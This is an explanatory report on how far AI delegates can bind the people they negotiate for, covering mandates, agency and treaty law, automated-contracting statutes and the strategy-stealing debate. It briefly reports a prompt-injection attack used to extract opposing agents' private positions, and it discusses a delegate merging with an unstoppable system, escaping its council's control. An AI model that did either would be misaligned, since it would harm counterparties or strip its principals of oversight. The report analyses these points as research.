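# How far AI delegates can commit the people they serve to collective agreements

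## What it means for an AI delegate to commit its principal

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or decides on behalf of a principal, which can be a person, a company, a town or a state. Liu notes in *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) that people have begun using such systems to handle refund disputes and medical bills and to sell a used bicycle. AI developers now write rules for how these systems should negotiate. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that when Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent acting for another, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side but does not represent the other side's interests.

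In a collective agreement, several principals each accept a burden or a limit in return for the others doing so, as when states cap their fishing fleets or neighbours ration water in a dry summer. (Labour lawyers use the term differently, for a contract between a union and an employer.) AI delegates could greatly help principals reach such agreements, because they can compare many possible deals, exchange proposals at any hour and write up the result. But they usually cannot accept a deal, because the council or board they serve has kept that decision for itself. A text that the delegates worked out in an afternoon may therefore wait weeks for approval.

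### Good intentions and the power to sign

A delegate's aims are distinct from its authority, though the two are easy to confuse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an intent-aligned AI system as one that is "trying to do what we want it to do". This definition covers neither skill nor authority. An intent-aligned delegate can misread its principal or bargain badly. It might also want exactly what its town wants and know which terms would serve the town best, but have no power to accept them.

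A delegate's authority comes from a mandate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that act on their own initiative, defines a mandate as the record of what an agent may do on its principal's behalf, including the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and any other constraints. The principal creates this record by authorising the agent and can revoke it. Even a thermostat's setting can count as a minimal mandate under this definition, because someone has given the device a task and can change or clear it at will. A thermostat doesn't care about its owner's comfort, so a mandate doesn't require good intentions, and an agent that has good intentions may still lack a mandate.

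In this report, an AI delegate commits its principal when it makes an agreement that the principal must then carry out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains an agent's power to bind its principal to a contract in roughly the same way.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, says the assistant must keep to the scope it has agreed with the user, even when a step outside that scope looks good for the user. If a wider scope would give much better results, the assistant should point this out and ask. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of a legal assistant that drafts a correct contract clause but has no authority to send it.

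Liu's benchmark, a set of simulated negotiations for testing AI models, lets a computer check separately whether a delegate is loyal and whether it stays within its authority. Each simulated principal has a reservation value, which is the worst terms it would accept, and a stricter threshold. The delegate may accept terms that meet the threshold without asking, but it must ask before accepting terms between the threshold and the reservation value. A delegate that accepts terms worse than the reservation value breaches its duty of loyalty. A delegate that accepts terms between the two without asking exceeds its authority, even though the principal would have approved them if asked.

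### Three towns and a river

Suppose three towns draw water from one river, and each has an AI delegate. A proposed pact would have all three towns cut their water use. Each town loses 2 by making the cut and gains 5 if all three join, for a net gain of 3. If any town stays out, nobody gains anything, and a town that has already made its cut is down 2.

This example is more favorable to cooperation than most real rivers are. No town can stay out and still benefit from the others' restraint, because the benefit disappears for everyone if any town stays out. Once the pact is running, a town that quietly went back to its old habits would save 2 but lose 5. All three towns want the same pact, so if it fails or arrives late, the cause is the way they reach agreement.

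An agreement of this sort has three stages: finding terms, becoming bound, and carrying the terms out. Treaty law separates these stages. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), states first settle a text. Each state then consents to be bound, by signature, ratification or another agreed means. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith. A two-thirds vote is normally enough to adopt a text at an international conference, but the vote does not bind any state, even those that voted in favour. The convention also provides for "full powers", a document in which a state names the person who may negotiate for it, sign for it or do both. If someone without such authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

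The towns' AI delegates may be excellent at finding terms, and software could also help carry out the pact by reading meters and reporting who is over the limit. AI delegates are constrained at the step in between, when a town becomes bound. A delegate without the authority to bind its town can't turn a finished text into an obligation, however good the text is.

### Four kinds of mandate

How much the delegate can do at that point depends on its mandate. The table shows four degrees of mandate, with the town council as the principal.

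| Mandate | What the delegate may do | In the river talks | Where a human has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory mandate | Discuss and draft, but not agree | Works out a draft pact with the other two delegates and brings it home | The council decides whether to pursue the draft and gives the town's consent itself |
| Mandate with ratification | Reach a provisional agreement that binds only once the principal approves it | Accepts the pact at a cost of 2, subject to the council's vote | The council approves or rejects the agreed text |
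| Bounded mandate | Make binding agreements within stated limits | Commits the town on the spot, if the limits allow a cost of up to 3 and all three towns join | The council sets the limits beforehand and decides on any offer outside them |
| Open mandate | Make any binding agreement it judges good for the principal | Commits the town at a cost of 2, or of 4, or to some other pact altogether | The council grants the mandate and can withdraw it, but votes on no particular deal |

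An exploratory mandate and a mandate with ratification both leave the council a vote before anything binds the town. After exploratory talks, the council has a draft that nobody has accepted, and it can reopen any line. With ratification, the other side has already provisionally accepted the exact wording, so the council's natural answer is yes or no. Diplomats have long worked this way. The United Nations convention on treaties lets a representative sign *ad referendum*, which becomes a full signature if the state confirms it, or sign subject to ratification. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. The equivalent for a town would be a duty not to drill new wells while its council decides.

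Under a bounded mandate, the council decides on a class of deals before any particular deal exists. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant that is about to book a business trip to London asks the user to confirm a scope with a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It can then make the bookings without asking each time. Every such scope must also have a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. Armesto and Kolb call the permitted region a "delegation envelope". The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and either escalates or does nothing outside it. In their example, a travel agent may make a domestic rebooking in the same cabin without asking if the fare rises by no more than $200.

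Bounds need careful drafting. If new flow data lead the other two delegates to ask our town for a deeper cut, at a cost of 4, the town would still gain 1, because it breaks even at a cost of 5 (its reservation value). But its delegate may accept a cost of only up to 3, so it has to ask the town first. A limit on each pact also does little to limit the total. Armesto and Kolb point out that steps that are allowed individually can be forbidden in combination, and a delegate that may accept a cost of 3 per pact could sign four pacts and commit the town to 12. And if the council forgets to write "only if the other two join", its delegate could commit the town to a cost of 2 with no benefit.

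An open mandate avoids these drafting problems but also removes the protection that the limits gave. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control for AI agents, describes this arrangement as full delegation, in which the agent "speaks for" the delegator without constraints. The council then relies on the delegate being intent-aligned and understanding the town well. It can withdraw the mandate to prevent further pacts, but withdrawal doesn't by itself undo a pact the delegate has already made.

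The principal may also be several people. *Overlaying Governance* allows for delegations that are valid only if a set number of a group's members approve, say three councillors out of five. The councillors must then reach their own collective agreement before their town's delegate has any authority to deal with other parties.

### Why a pact is harder than a sale

Someone selling a bicycle through an AI delegate needs only one buyer. If a buyer's delegate has to check with the buyer before agreeing, the seller can wait or sell to someone else. But an agreement among the three river towns needs all of them, so each town's approval procedure becomes a problem for the other two.

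No one can overrule a town that hesitates, either. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that belong to different principals, starts from this difficulty. When all the agents work for one principal, that principal can settle any conflict. Several independent principals have no one in that position, so they must resolve conflicts through mutual agreement, a rule they adopted in advance, or an arbiter they all accept. Similarly, under treaty law, a treaty enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented, unless those states agree otherwise.

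Each town's concession also makes sense only if the others make theirs. Suppose a town must begin its cut as soon as it joins, without knowing what the other two will do. If each of them joins independently with probability *p*, the town's expected result is 5*p*² − 2, which is positive only when *p* is above about 0.63. A council that gives each neighbour a 50% chance of approving expects to lose 0.75 by joining, so it should stay out. Its neighbours face the same calculation, so all three councils can reasonably refuse a pact they all want.

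The standard remedy is a clause under which nobody cuts anything until everybody has consented. Joining then can't hurt a town, whatever the others do, because the town no longer risks losing 2 for nothing. But the pact still needs all three approvals. If each council approves with probability 0.9, again independently, the pact has a 73 percent chance of passing. With ten towns, the chance drops to 35 percent.

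Timing works similarly, because the pact starts on the day of the last approval. Suppose two delegates have bounded mandates and the third has a mandate with ratification by a town council that meets once a month. The first two towns are ready within minutes but must wait for the council, so their wider mandates have so far gained them nothing. An amendment is worse than a delay, because changing even one line creates a different pact, which the other two towns must review again. Circumstances can also change in the meantime. In 30 percent of Liu's situations, the simulated principals tighten their limits partway through the talks, and a delegate that keeps using the old limit can commit its principal to terms the principal no longer accepts.

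### What approval costs and what it protects

There is some evidence that AI agents working for different people lose more time to waiting than to thinking. Qian and colleagues had three agents review code across one another's modules. The job took 132 seconds when a human passed the work along one step at a time, and 27 seconds under their protocol. The time the agents spent on their own decisions barely changed, from 63 seconds to 57, so most of the saving came from shorter waits between decisions. However, code review among cooperative agents is very different from negotiating water rights, and a faster channel between agents does not give them the authority to make concessions.

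*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) addressed the question of authority more directly. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips, to which each player attached different private values. The same AI model played a different role in each of three games: an Advisor that recommended a move, a Coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate that made the move without letting the player veto it. Players could decline the help on any turn. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had captured about 54 percent of the possible gains. Access to the Delegate raised that by about 8 percentage points, while the Advisor and the Coach made no clear difference, apparently because people watered down or ignored the model's proposals. Yet 44 percent of the players said they would choose the Advisor next time, and only 19 percent the Delegate.

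The gain is suggestive at best, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the model took about ten of them, which left less time to consider its advice. Each trade needed only one willing partner, so the game never required all three players to agree.

It is unclear whether AI delegates' lack of authority to commit their principals limits how fast and how fully people with AI help can coordinate. If it does, that could weaken the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy by which unaligned AI could gain lasting influence. AI systems that serve no one don't have to wait for a council's approval, so they might coordinate faster and more fully. But the limit might be slight if councils can vote quickly on well-prepared texts, or if most of the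 delay in hard negotiations comes from real disagreement.

The other question is whether lifting the limit weakens human control. As mandates widen, people decide earlier, less often and in more general terms. Corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let its principals correct, change or stop it, addresses only part of this concern, because a town that can halt its delegate may still owe its neighbours the cut in water use that the delegate promised yesterday. But frequent approval can also weaken control. OpenAI warns that a user who must confirm every trivial step may get used to confirming everything. It is unclear whether a council that approves forty pacts a week with little scrutiny has more control over its water than one that sets a firm limit and checks what its delegate did with it.

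## What authority AI delegates have today

A court may hold a company to an offer that its AI delegate accepted, even if the company had forbidden the delegate to accept any offer. People who believe that AI delegates can't commit anyone are mostly thinking of what the delegates are permitted to do. Whether a delegate can legally commit someone depends on how the law treats people who act for others, and whether that law applies to software.

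### How a human agent commits a principal

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) starts from actual authority, which covers what the principal has indicated and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to need. In the paper's example, someone asks an agent to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. An agent who chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable lately has probably stayed within that authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and owes the principal the extra $50.

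Apparent authority protects outsiders, who usually can't see an agent's instructions. It exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal. If a brewery has for years honoured whatever its water manager signed, a supplier can generally rely on the next signature, even if an internal memo has since capped the manager's spending.

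A principal can also adopt a deal after the fact. Suppose the water manager signs a contract well outside the job, and the brewery, knowing the terms, takes the water and keeps it. The brewery has then ratified the contract, which counts as authorised from the start. Agency lawyers use "ratification" only for approving an unauthorised act afterwards. Under a mandate with ratification, the delegate has not acted without authority, because everyone knew from the outset that its agreement was provisional.

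### Agent or tool

Deborah DeMott, a law professor and the sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law, argued in 2026 that an AI agent is not a legal agent. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik 2026) reviews her argument. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty, stays under the principal's control and must pay for losses it causes, so it needs property of its own. Software is not a person and has no legal capacity to do any of this. More sophisticated software would still lack that capacity, because legislatures decide who has it. DeMott therefore calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user".

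DeMott also warns against borrowing from agency law piecemeal. The law treats a principal as knowing whatever its agent knows that is material to the agent's duties. If AI systems were legal agents, a user might be treated as knowing everything the system had processed or could have inferred. DeMott sees some use in this, since it would simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik is more doubtful, because the doctrine developed around human knowledge and what a neural network "knows" is hard to extract.

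Other scholars want to keep more of agency law. Kolt (2026) applies its rules and theory to the governance of AI agents. Riedl and Desai accept that software is not equivalent to a human agent and can't face penalties, but they think agency law covers two problems that computer scientists have neglected, loyalty and disclosure. An AI agent asked to buy an item for under $500 might find it at $425 and at $450 but buy the more expensive one because its developer has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Disclosure matters because the seller needs to know whom it is dealing with. Riedl and Desai would have developers align their systems to follow both duties.

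Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that current agency law can't deal with the hidden parties who influence AI agents, but favors adapting its tools over abandoning them. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering already addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably better than legal penalties do with human agents. They point especially to client-server design, in which a provider's machines handle users' requests.

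These positions conflict less than they seem to. DeMott's account of present law is convincing, and Riedl and Desai largely concede it. They and Lee add arguments about the duties that someone should owe to the user. Those duties matter a great deal to a user whose delegate was disloyal, but they don't determine whether the seller can enforce the sale.

### How a tool can commit its user

On DeMott's argument, an AI delegate isn't an agent and so has no authority. This tends to make its user easier to bind, because the user loses a defense that the principal of a human agent has. When a human agent oversteps, the principal can object that the agent had no authority, and the outsider must then show apparent authority or ratification. The user of a tool can't make this objection. An acceptance sent by fax, for example, belongs to whoever was using the machine. Mik makes this point against DeMott,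 who would use apparent authority to make users answerable for their AI tools. Mik replies that the doctrine isn't needed if the system is a tool.

Suppose that three breweries, instead of three towns, share the river, and one has told its delegate to accept a cut costing no more than 3. The delegate accepts a cut costing 4. If a human negotiator had done this, the brewery could argue about what its neighbours had reason to believe about the negotiator's authority, and it might recover the difference from the negotiator. With an AI delegate, the acceptance appears to be the brewery's own. The brewery could perhaps recover the difference from the developer, under the terms of service it agreed to, but from nobody else.

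Ordinary contract law gives an organization some protection from commitments its AI delegate makes. A message marked "subject to our board's approval" is not an acceptance, whether a person or an AI sent it. Courts can also often undo a deal that rests on a mistake the other side knew about.

### What the statutes provide

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act was published in 1999 as a model for US states. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract by interacting, even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. Despite its name, an electronic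 agent is a tool under the act. Its drafters reasoned that people supply the intention a contract requires when they program the machine and put it to use.

Section 14 removes the objection that no human was involved, but other law determines whose act the message was and what the terms mean. Hoppe (2026) writes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that because AI systems have no legal personhood, US law must attribute everything they do to a person or a company, even when neither the user nor the developer foresaw it.

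The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published the text with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a state enacts it, but this one shows what trade lawyers from many countries could agree on. Under article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated output is. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The guide's factors for identifying the user include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular step.

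Article 8 is an exception that states may choose to adopt. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to a different rule.

Article 8 would probably not help the brewery that capped its delegate at 3. A cost of 4 is an ordinary outcome of such talks, and the neighbours had no way of knowing about the cap. If the delegate had agreed to a cost of 40 for a gain of 5, the neighbours should have seen that something had gone wrong, and they could not hold the brewery to the deal. So the exception covers absurd deals much better than modest overruns, even though a bounded mandate is mainly meant to prevent modest overruns.

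A brewery can protect itself more simply by agreeing with its neighbours, before the delegates start, that no acceptance counts until a director confirms it. Article 7 gives effect to such a procedure. Standard wording may become available, as *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, though the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them.

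### Quoine and Moffatt

Singapore's Court of Appeal decided the best-known case on contracts between machines, *Quoine v B2C2*, in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm whose software quoted prices there without human involvement. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off its own quoting program from outside price data, which left few orders on the exchange. B2C2's program then fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform was closing out the positions of traders who had borrowed on the exchange, and it automatically bought ether for them at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

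A majority of the court held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its own contract with B2C2 by reversing them. Quoine had argued that the traders were mistaken and that B2C2 must have known it. Because the programs only did what their programmers had set them to do, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew, from the writing of the program up to the trades. It found that the programmer had not set the price to exploit anybody's mistake. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have thought, and such a trader would have recognised an error at once. Article 8 seems closer to Mance's view, because it depends on what the other party should have known.

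The majority's test is hard to apply to current AI delegates. B2C2's programmer chose the figure of 10, but nobody at an AI developer chooses the terms a language model will accept in a particular negotiation, so a court would learn very little from the programmer's state of mind. The judges might look at the user's instructions instead, or move toward Mance's approach. But the traders whose positions Quoine's software closed out never decided to buy ether at that price, and the court still treated the purchases as theirs.

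In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a death in the family, that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled this out for completed trips. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's information, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

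In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline had to compensate a customer who relied on careless information from its chatbot. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, though people often cite the case as one in which a chatbot committed its owner to a discount. The difference may be small for a principal, since it pays either way, but it is larger for several parties to a pact. If they agree to limit how much water each takes from a river, for example, compensating them after a breach doesn't restore the water.

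### Delaware's proposal for AI-managed companies

If legal capacity comes from legislation, a legislature could grant some. Delaware, the legal home of about 2.3 million businesses, is considering a form of this. In July 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) set out the idea of an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. John Nay heads the firm Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

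Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AI agent would manage the company's business. The bill expressly calls this manager "an agent of the AIC" and defines "person", where the word refers to the manager, to include an AI agent. That would answer DeMott's main objection by statute. It would also have the consequence DeMott warned about, because the company would be presumed to know any fact that its AI agent holds or can derive from its training. The company could sue and be sued, and the agent would have to record each of its actions.

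Each company would have a single owner, who would keep it adequately funded. The owner would not be liable for the company's debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or business that the owner knew or should have known fell outside the company's stated purpose. The state would first test the idea in a 30-month programme, during which these companies could deal only with other legal entities, not with individuals. Before dealing with anyone, they would have to disclose the liability shield and when the test ends.

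Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November that the bill was still a draft and had not been introduced in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced next year. The bill already has opponents. James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about it in October, and Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker called its liability shield excessively generous (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

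Even if the law passes, it would do little for collective agreements among existing principals. The AI agent would commit the new company and its capital, not the company's owners. Only individuals and Delaware business entities could own such a company, so a town could not use one to join a river pact. A neighbour might reasonably put little trust in a long-term promise from a company whose test ends after two years.

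### States and towns

It is harder for a state to consent to a treaty by accident. Under article 2 of the Vienna Convention, the document that gives a negotiator full powers must designate a "person or persons". Under article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act involved in concluding a treaty without this document. Ambassadors and delegates to conferences can adopt a treaty's text without full powers, but they need them to consent to be bound by it. Everyone else must produce full powers, unless the states concerned evidently meant to do without them.

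The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't define "person", but its drafters clearly had human representatives in mind, and the natural reading excludes software. So if two foreign ministries' AI delegates exchanged acceptances today, they would not create a treaty between their states.

States could probably get around this, since they may agree on any means of expressing consent. Two governments could sign an ordinary treaty under which matching messages from their AI delegates adjust a fishing quota by up to 5 percent a year. The delegates would then have limited authority under a treaty signed by humans.

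Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't escape its consent because its representative exceeded a specific restriction, unless it told the other negotiating states about the restriction beforehand. If a cabinet has privately capped a cut at 3 and its foreign minister signs for 4 on an AI delegate's advice, the cap does not release the state. This rule resembles apparent authority in private law. A government has to reveal its limits if it wants their protection, which may weaken its bargaining position.

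Towns are not parties to treaties, and domestic law usually treats them differently from companies. A council's powers come from a statute or charter, which often reserves major decisions for a vote. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that anyone dealing with the federal government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority, and many American courts apply a similar rule to local government. If a river town's delegate accepted a pact without a legally required council vote, the town's neighbours probably could not enforce it.

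### What companies and developers allow

In private business, AI systems already close deals. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate binding supplier contracts, in numbers no human team could handle. Quinn describes Andon Market, an experimental shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff.

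Each company decides how large a deal such software may close alone, and PYMNTS describes companies as still working out how much authority to give it. Like the sale of a bicycle, each of these deals needs only one willing partner, and none is a collective agreement.

A counterparty can also manipulate an AI agent. PYMNTS describes a contest of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one successful entrant used prompt injection (instructions planted in its messages) to make opposing agents reveal their private positions. The same technique might make an agent accept bad terms. A law with article 8 would help the victim, because a counterparty that planted the instructions could hardly claim it thought the acceptance was expected. But the victim would first have to discover the injection.

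AI developers' published rules set different limits. When OpenAI's Model Spec lets an assistant pursue high-stakes activities on its own, the scope agreed with the user must specify which side effects are acceptable, such as costs or actions in the user's name, and when the assistant must stop for approval. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. It also says Claude should avoid waiting idly on long tasks, for example by finding a way to ask a human a question and keeping its choices reversible in the meantime. If another AI agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved.

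Neither set of rules forbids binding commitments. By default, both expect the delegate to ask before making one, and both let a principal grant wider authority in advance. The other party to a deal, such as a supplier, can't see whether the delegate asked before accepting, and a failure to ask would not normally release the user from the contract.

### Missing, withheld and unintended authority

The law therefore prevents AI delegates from committing their principals mainly when those principals are states making treaties or public bodies whose decisions require a vote. Many of the most important collective agreements, on water, fishing or weapons, involve such principals. Widening their delegates' mandates would take a new treaty or statute, even if AI models improve.

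Companies and individuals can mostly choose how much authority to give their delegates. A brewery could authorize its delegate today to make agreements within set limits, and US law would generally enforce the resulting contract. If breweries keep final approval for themselves, it is presumably because they are cautious and distrust the software, and both reasons could fade as the software improves.

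The same companies and individuals also risk giving delegates authority they never meant to give. If a delegate disobeys an instruction to "negotiate but don't sign", the instruction protects the principal only if the other side knew about it. A principal that wants its delegate only to explore terms should tell the other parties so at the start and withhold the technical means of accepting, such as access to a signing key or a payment account.

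## Whether missing authority leaves people behind AI systems that coordinate freely

How far the three river towns fall behind AI systems that serve nobody depends on what can happen before the councils vote and on whether those systems would reach agreement easily.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) starts from an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. The people can be split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, no group should end up with less than the AI, so each gets about 1 percent, and people should expect to keep about 99 percent in the long run.

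The argument fails if the AI can do something that no group of people can match. The strategy-stealing assumption rules this out. In Christiano's version, a group of people of similar size can always win a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can later use as they choose. The name comes from game theory. Christiano pictures people's AI searching for good plans in the same way that a rival did, rather than watching the rival and copying its moves.

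Christiano's ninth reason the assumption could fail, "short-term unity and coordination", is that some actors have long-term goals that are easy to write down and reason about, and AI systems may be more likely than people to have such goals. These actors can work out an explicit compromise between their goals and pursue it together, whereas people who pool their resources usually have to set up a body to decide repeatedly how to use them. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden summarised this reason as "easier to coordinate around simpler goals".

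A failure of this kind would upset Taylor's symmetry even if every group of people were as clever as the AI. If ten AI systems and 90 groups of people held 1 percent each, the AI systems acting together would outweigh any single group by ten to one, and they might defeat the groups one at a time if the groups couldn't combine. Missing authority makes this worse, because even if two towns had simple goals, their delegates couldn't join forces until both councils agreed.

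### Merging and the off switch

The argument that people would fall badly behind comes mainly from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai expects AI systems to coordinate much more easily than people can, and on a larger scale, for example by merging. Suppose two systems have utility functions *U* and *V*, which assign higher numbers to the outcomes each system prefers. They could jointly build a successor that maximises *wU* + (1 − *w*)*V*, with the weight *w* set by bargaining, and hand over everything they control to it.

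A merger would largely remove the problem of enforcement. A party to an ordinary agreement may break it when the time comes to keep it, but the merged AI would have the compromise as its own goal. Dai thinks the difficulty of enforcing agreements usually hampers coordination more than haggling does, and gives the example of two countries considering war. Country A would have a 90 percent chance of beating country B, and fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could avoid this cost by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces. But if the tenth face came up, A could attack anyway, which would raise B's overall chance of defeat from 90 to 99 percent. B therefore has good reason to refuse the die roll, in which case the countries fight.

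Dai argues that machines able to merge would have no reason of their own to maintain laws, because they don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This challenges the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the same laws kept the peace among the machines and between machines and people.

The other consequence concerns corrigibility. A town's AI delegate, which the council can stop or change at any time, might consider merging with a system that nobody can stop. If the successor kept the council's off switch, the council could cancel the other system's half of the bargain at any time, so that system would have little reason to merge. Without the switch, the delegate would have removed itself from the council's control. Dai concludes that such a merger seems impossible.

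Two corrigible delegates that answer to different councils have a similar difficulty. If either council can stop the successor alone, each town's water supply depends on its neighbour's goodwill. If both must agree to stop it, neither town alone can halt the system that runs its pumps. A wider mandate doesn't help. Even if a council let its delegate sign anything, the delegate still couldn't merge in Dai's sense while the council kept the power to change or stop it.

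In the comments under Christiano's post, Dai argued that an AI which defers to its user's short-term preferences will also defer to the user's mistakes, and so will do worse than one that pursues long-term goals directly. Christiano answered that he had in mind a preference more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than an order to start a car company. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing gave much narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of using "short-term preferences" to mean narrow ones when arguing for safety and broad ones when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano replied that those examples described a step in training, and that the AI people finally deployed would know as much as unaligned AI does about which resources are useful.

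That addresses the charge of incompetence better than the question of authority. An instruction to acquire influence and keep the user in control of it is close to an open mandate, so the strategy-stealing assumption seems to require delegates with considerably more authority than most principals now give them.

### What the waiting adds up to

Some simple arithmetic shows when approval matters. All the figures are illustrative.

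Suppose the three river towns take 50 days to reach a pact. Their delegates go through ten rounds of proposals, and after each round the councils need two days to approve the next step. Approval therefore takes 20 days, or 40 percent of the total. The other 30 days go on drafting, modelling the river and exchanging offers. If better AI cut those 30 days to nothing, the towns would still need 20 days, so they would reach a pact at most 2.5 times as fast. In general, if approval takes up a fraction *a* of the time, removing every other delay makes the process at most 1/*a* times as fast.

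The towns could finish much sooner by approving less often. If the delegates worked through all ten rounds alone and brought home one text, approval would take two days. With instant drafting, the whole pact would then take two days instead of 50, making it 25 times as fast, and each council would still vote before anything bound its town. Most of the loss in this example comes from consulting the councils ten times, which a mandate with ratification avoids.

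But even a single vote is less likely to succeed as principals are added. With 20 principals, each approving with an independent probability of 0.95, the text passes only 36 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance, each would have to approve with a probability of about 0.995. AI delegates might get close to that if they knew their principals well enough to avoid presenting terms that any of them would reject. The assumption of independence is also pessimistic, because councils that read the same evidence tend to vote alike. If all 20 always voted the same way, the text would pass 95 percent of the time. On the other hand, a council that knows the pact can't start without it may hold out for better terms.

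The harm from a delay depends on how fast others' resources are growing. Suppose a group's resources sit idle for 20 days while it waits for approval, and everyone else's double every year. The group ends up about 4 percent behind where it would have been. If resources double every month, it ends up 37 percent behind. With a single two-day approval, the losses are about 0.4 and 4.5 percent. These figures overstate the damage, since few groups would leave everything idle while they negotiated, but they count only one agreement. A group that needed a new agreement every month would fall further behind each time. Dai's side of the argument is right about the size of the handicap only if the world changes very quickly or people need a great many agreements.

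### Lotteries, shares and votes

Christiano suggests ways people could get most of the benefit of unity without agreeing on what they ultimately want. They could hold lotteries over influence, divide the proceeds of a joint project and negotiate later, or hold votes that can overrule particular uses of shared resources. None of these requires anyone to write down a utility function. A lottery or a division of proceeds also leaves each party with its own resources and an AI it can still stop, which avoids the difficulty Dai raised about merging. But all of these arrangements require someone with the authority to agree to them.

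The three towns could build a reservoir together and avoid arguing over its use by drawing lots for the right to decide. But each council has to bind itself before the draw, since a town that loses will want to withdraw its consent, which is the same problem as with the ten-sided die. A delegate could enter the draw only under a bounded mandate that covered such bets.

Lotteries may also suit AI systems better than they suit people. Say the reservoir holds 9 units of water, so a town with a one-in-three chance of winning it can expect 3 units on average. A system whose goal is to add up units would value that chance as much as a certain 3 units. But a town needs its first unit far more than its ninth. If the value of water to the town grows with the square root of the amount, the town would value the chance the same as a certain 1 unit, so it would give up as much as two-thirds of the expected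 water to avoid the gamble. A party bargaining over vast resources in the distant future might care less about this risk, but a council with an election coming would care a great deal.

Dividing the proceeds is easier for the council. The towns agree on a formula, say a third of the water each, and each town later decides what to do with its share. The council has to authorise only the contribution and the formula, and both fit into a bounded mandate, such as paying up to 2 and accepting no less than a third. Trades between the towns can wait until the reservoir is full. Those trades will need approval too, so part of the delay has only moved, though perhaps to a time when speed matters less. The remedy doesn't work for things that can't be divided, such as the decision whether to build a dam at all.

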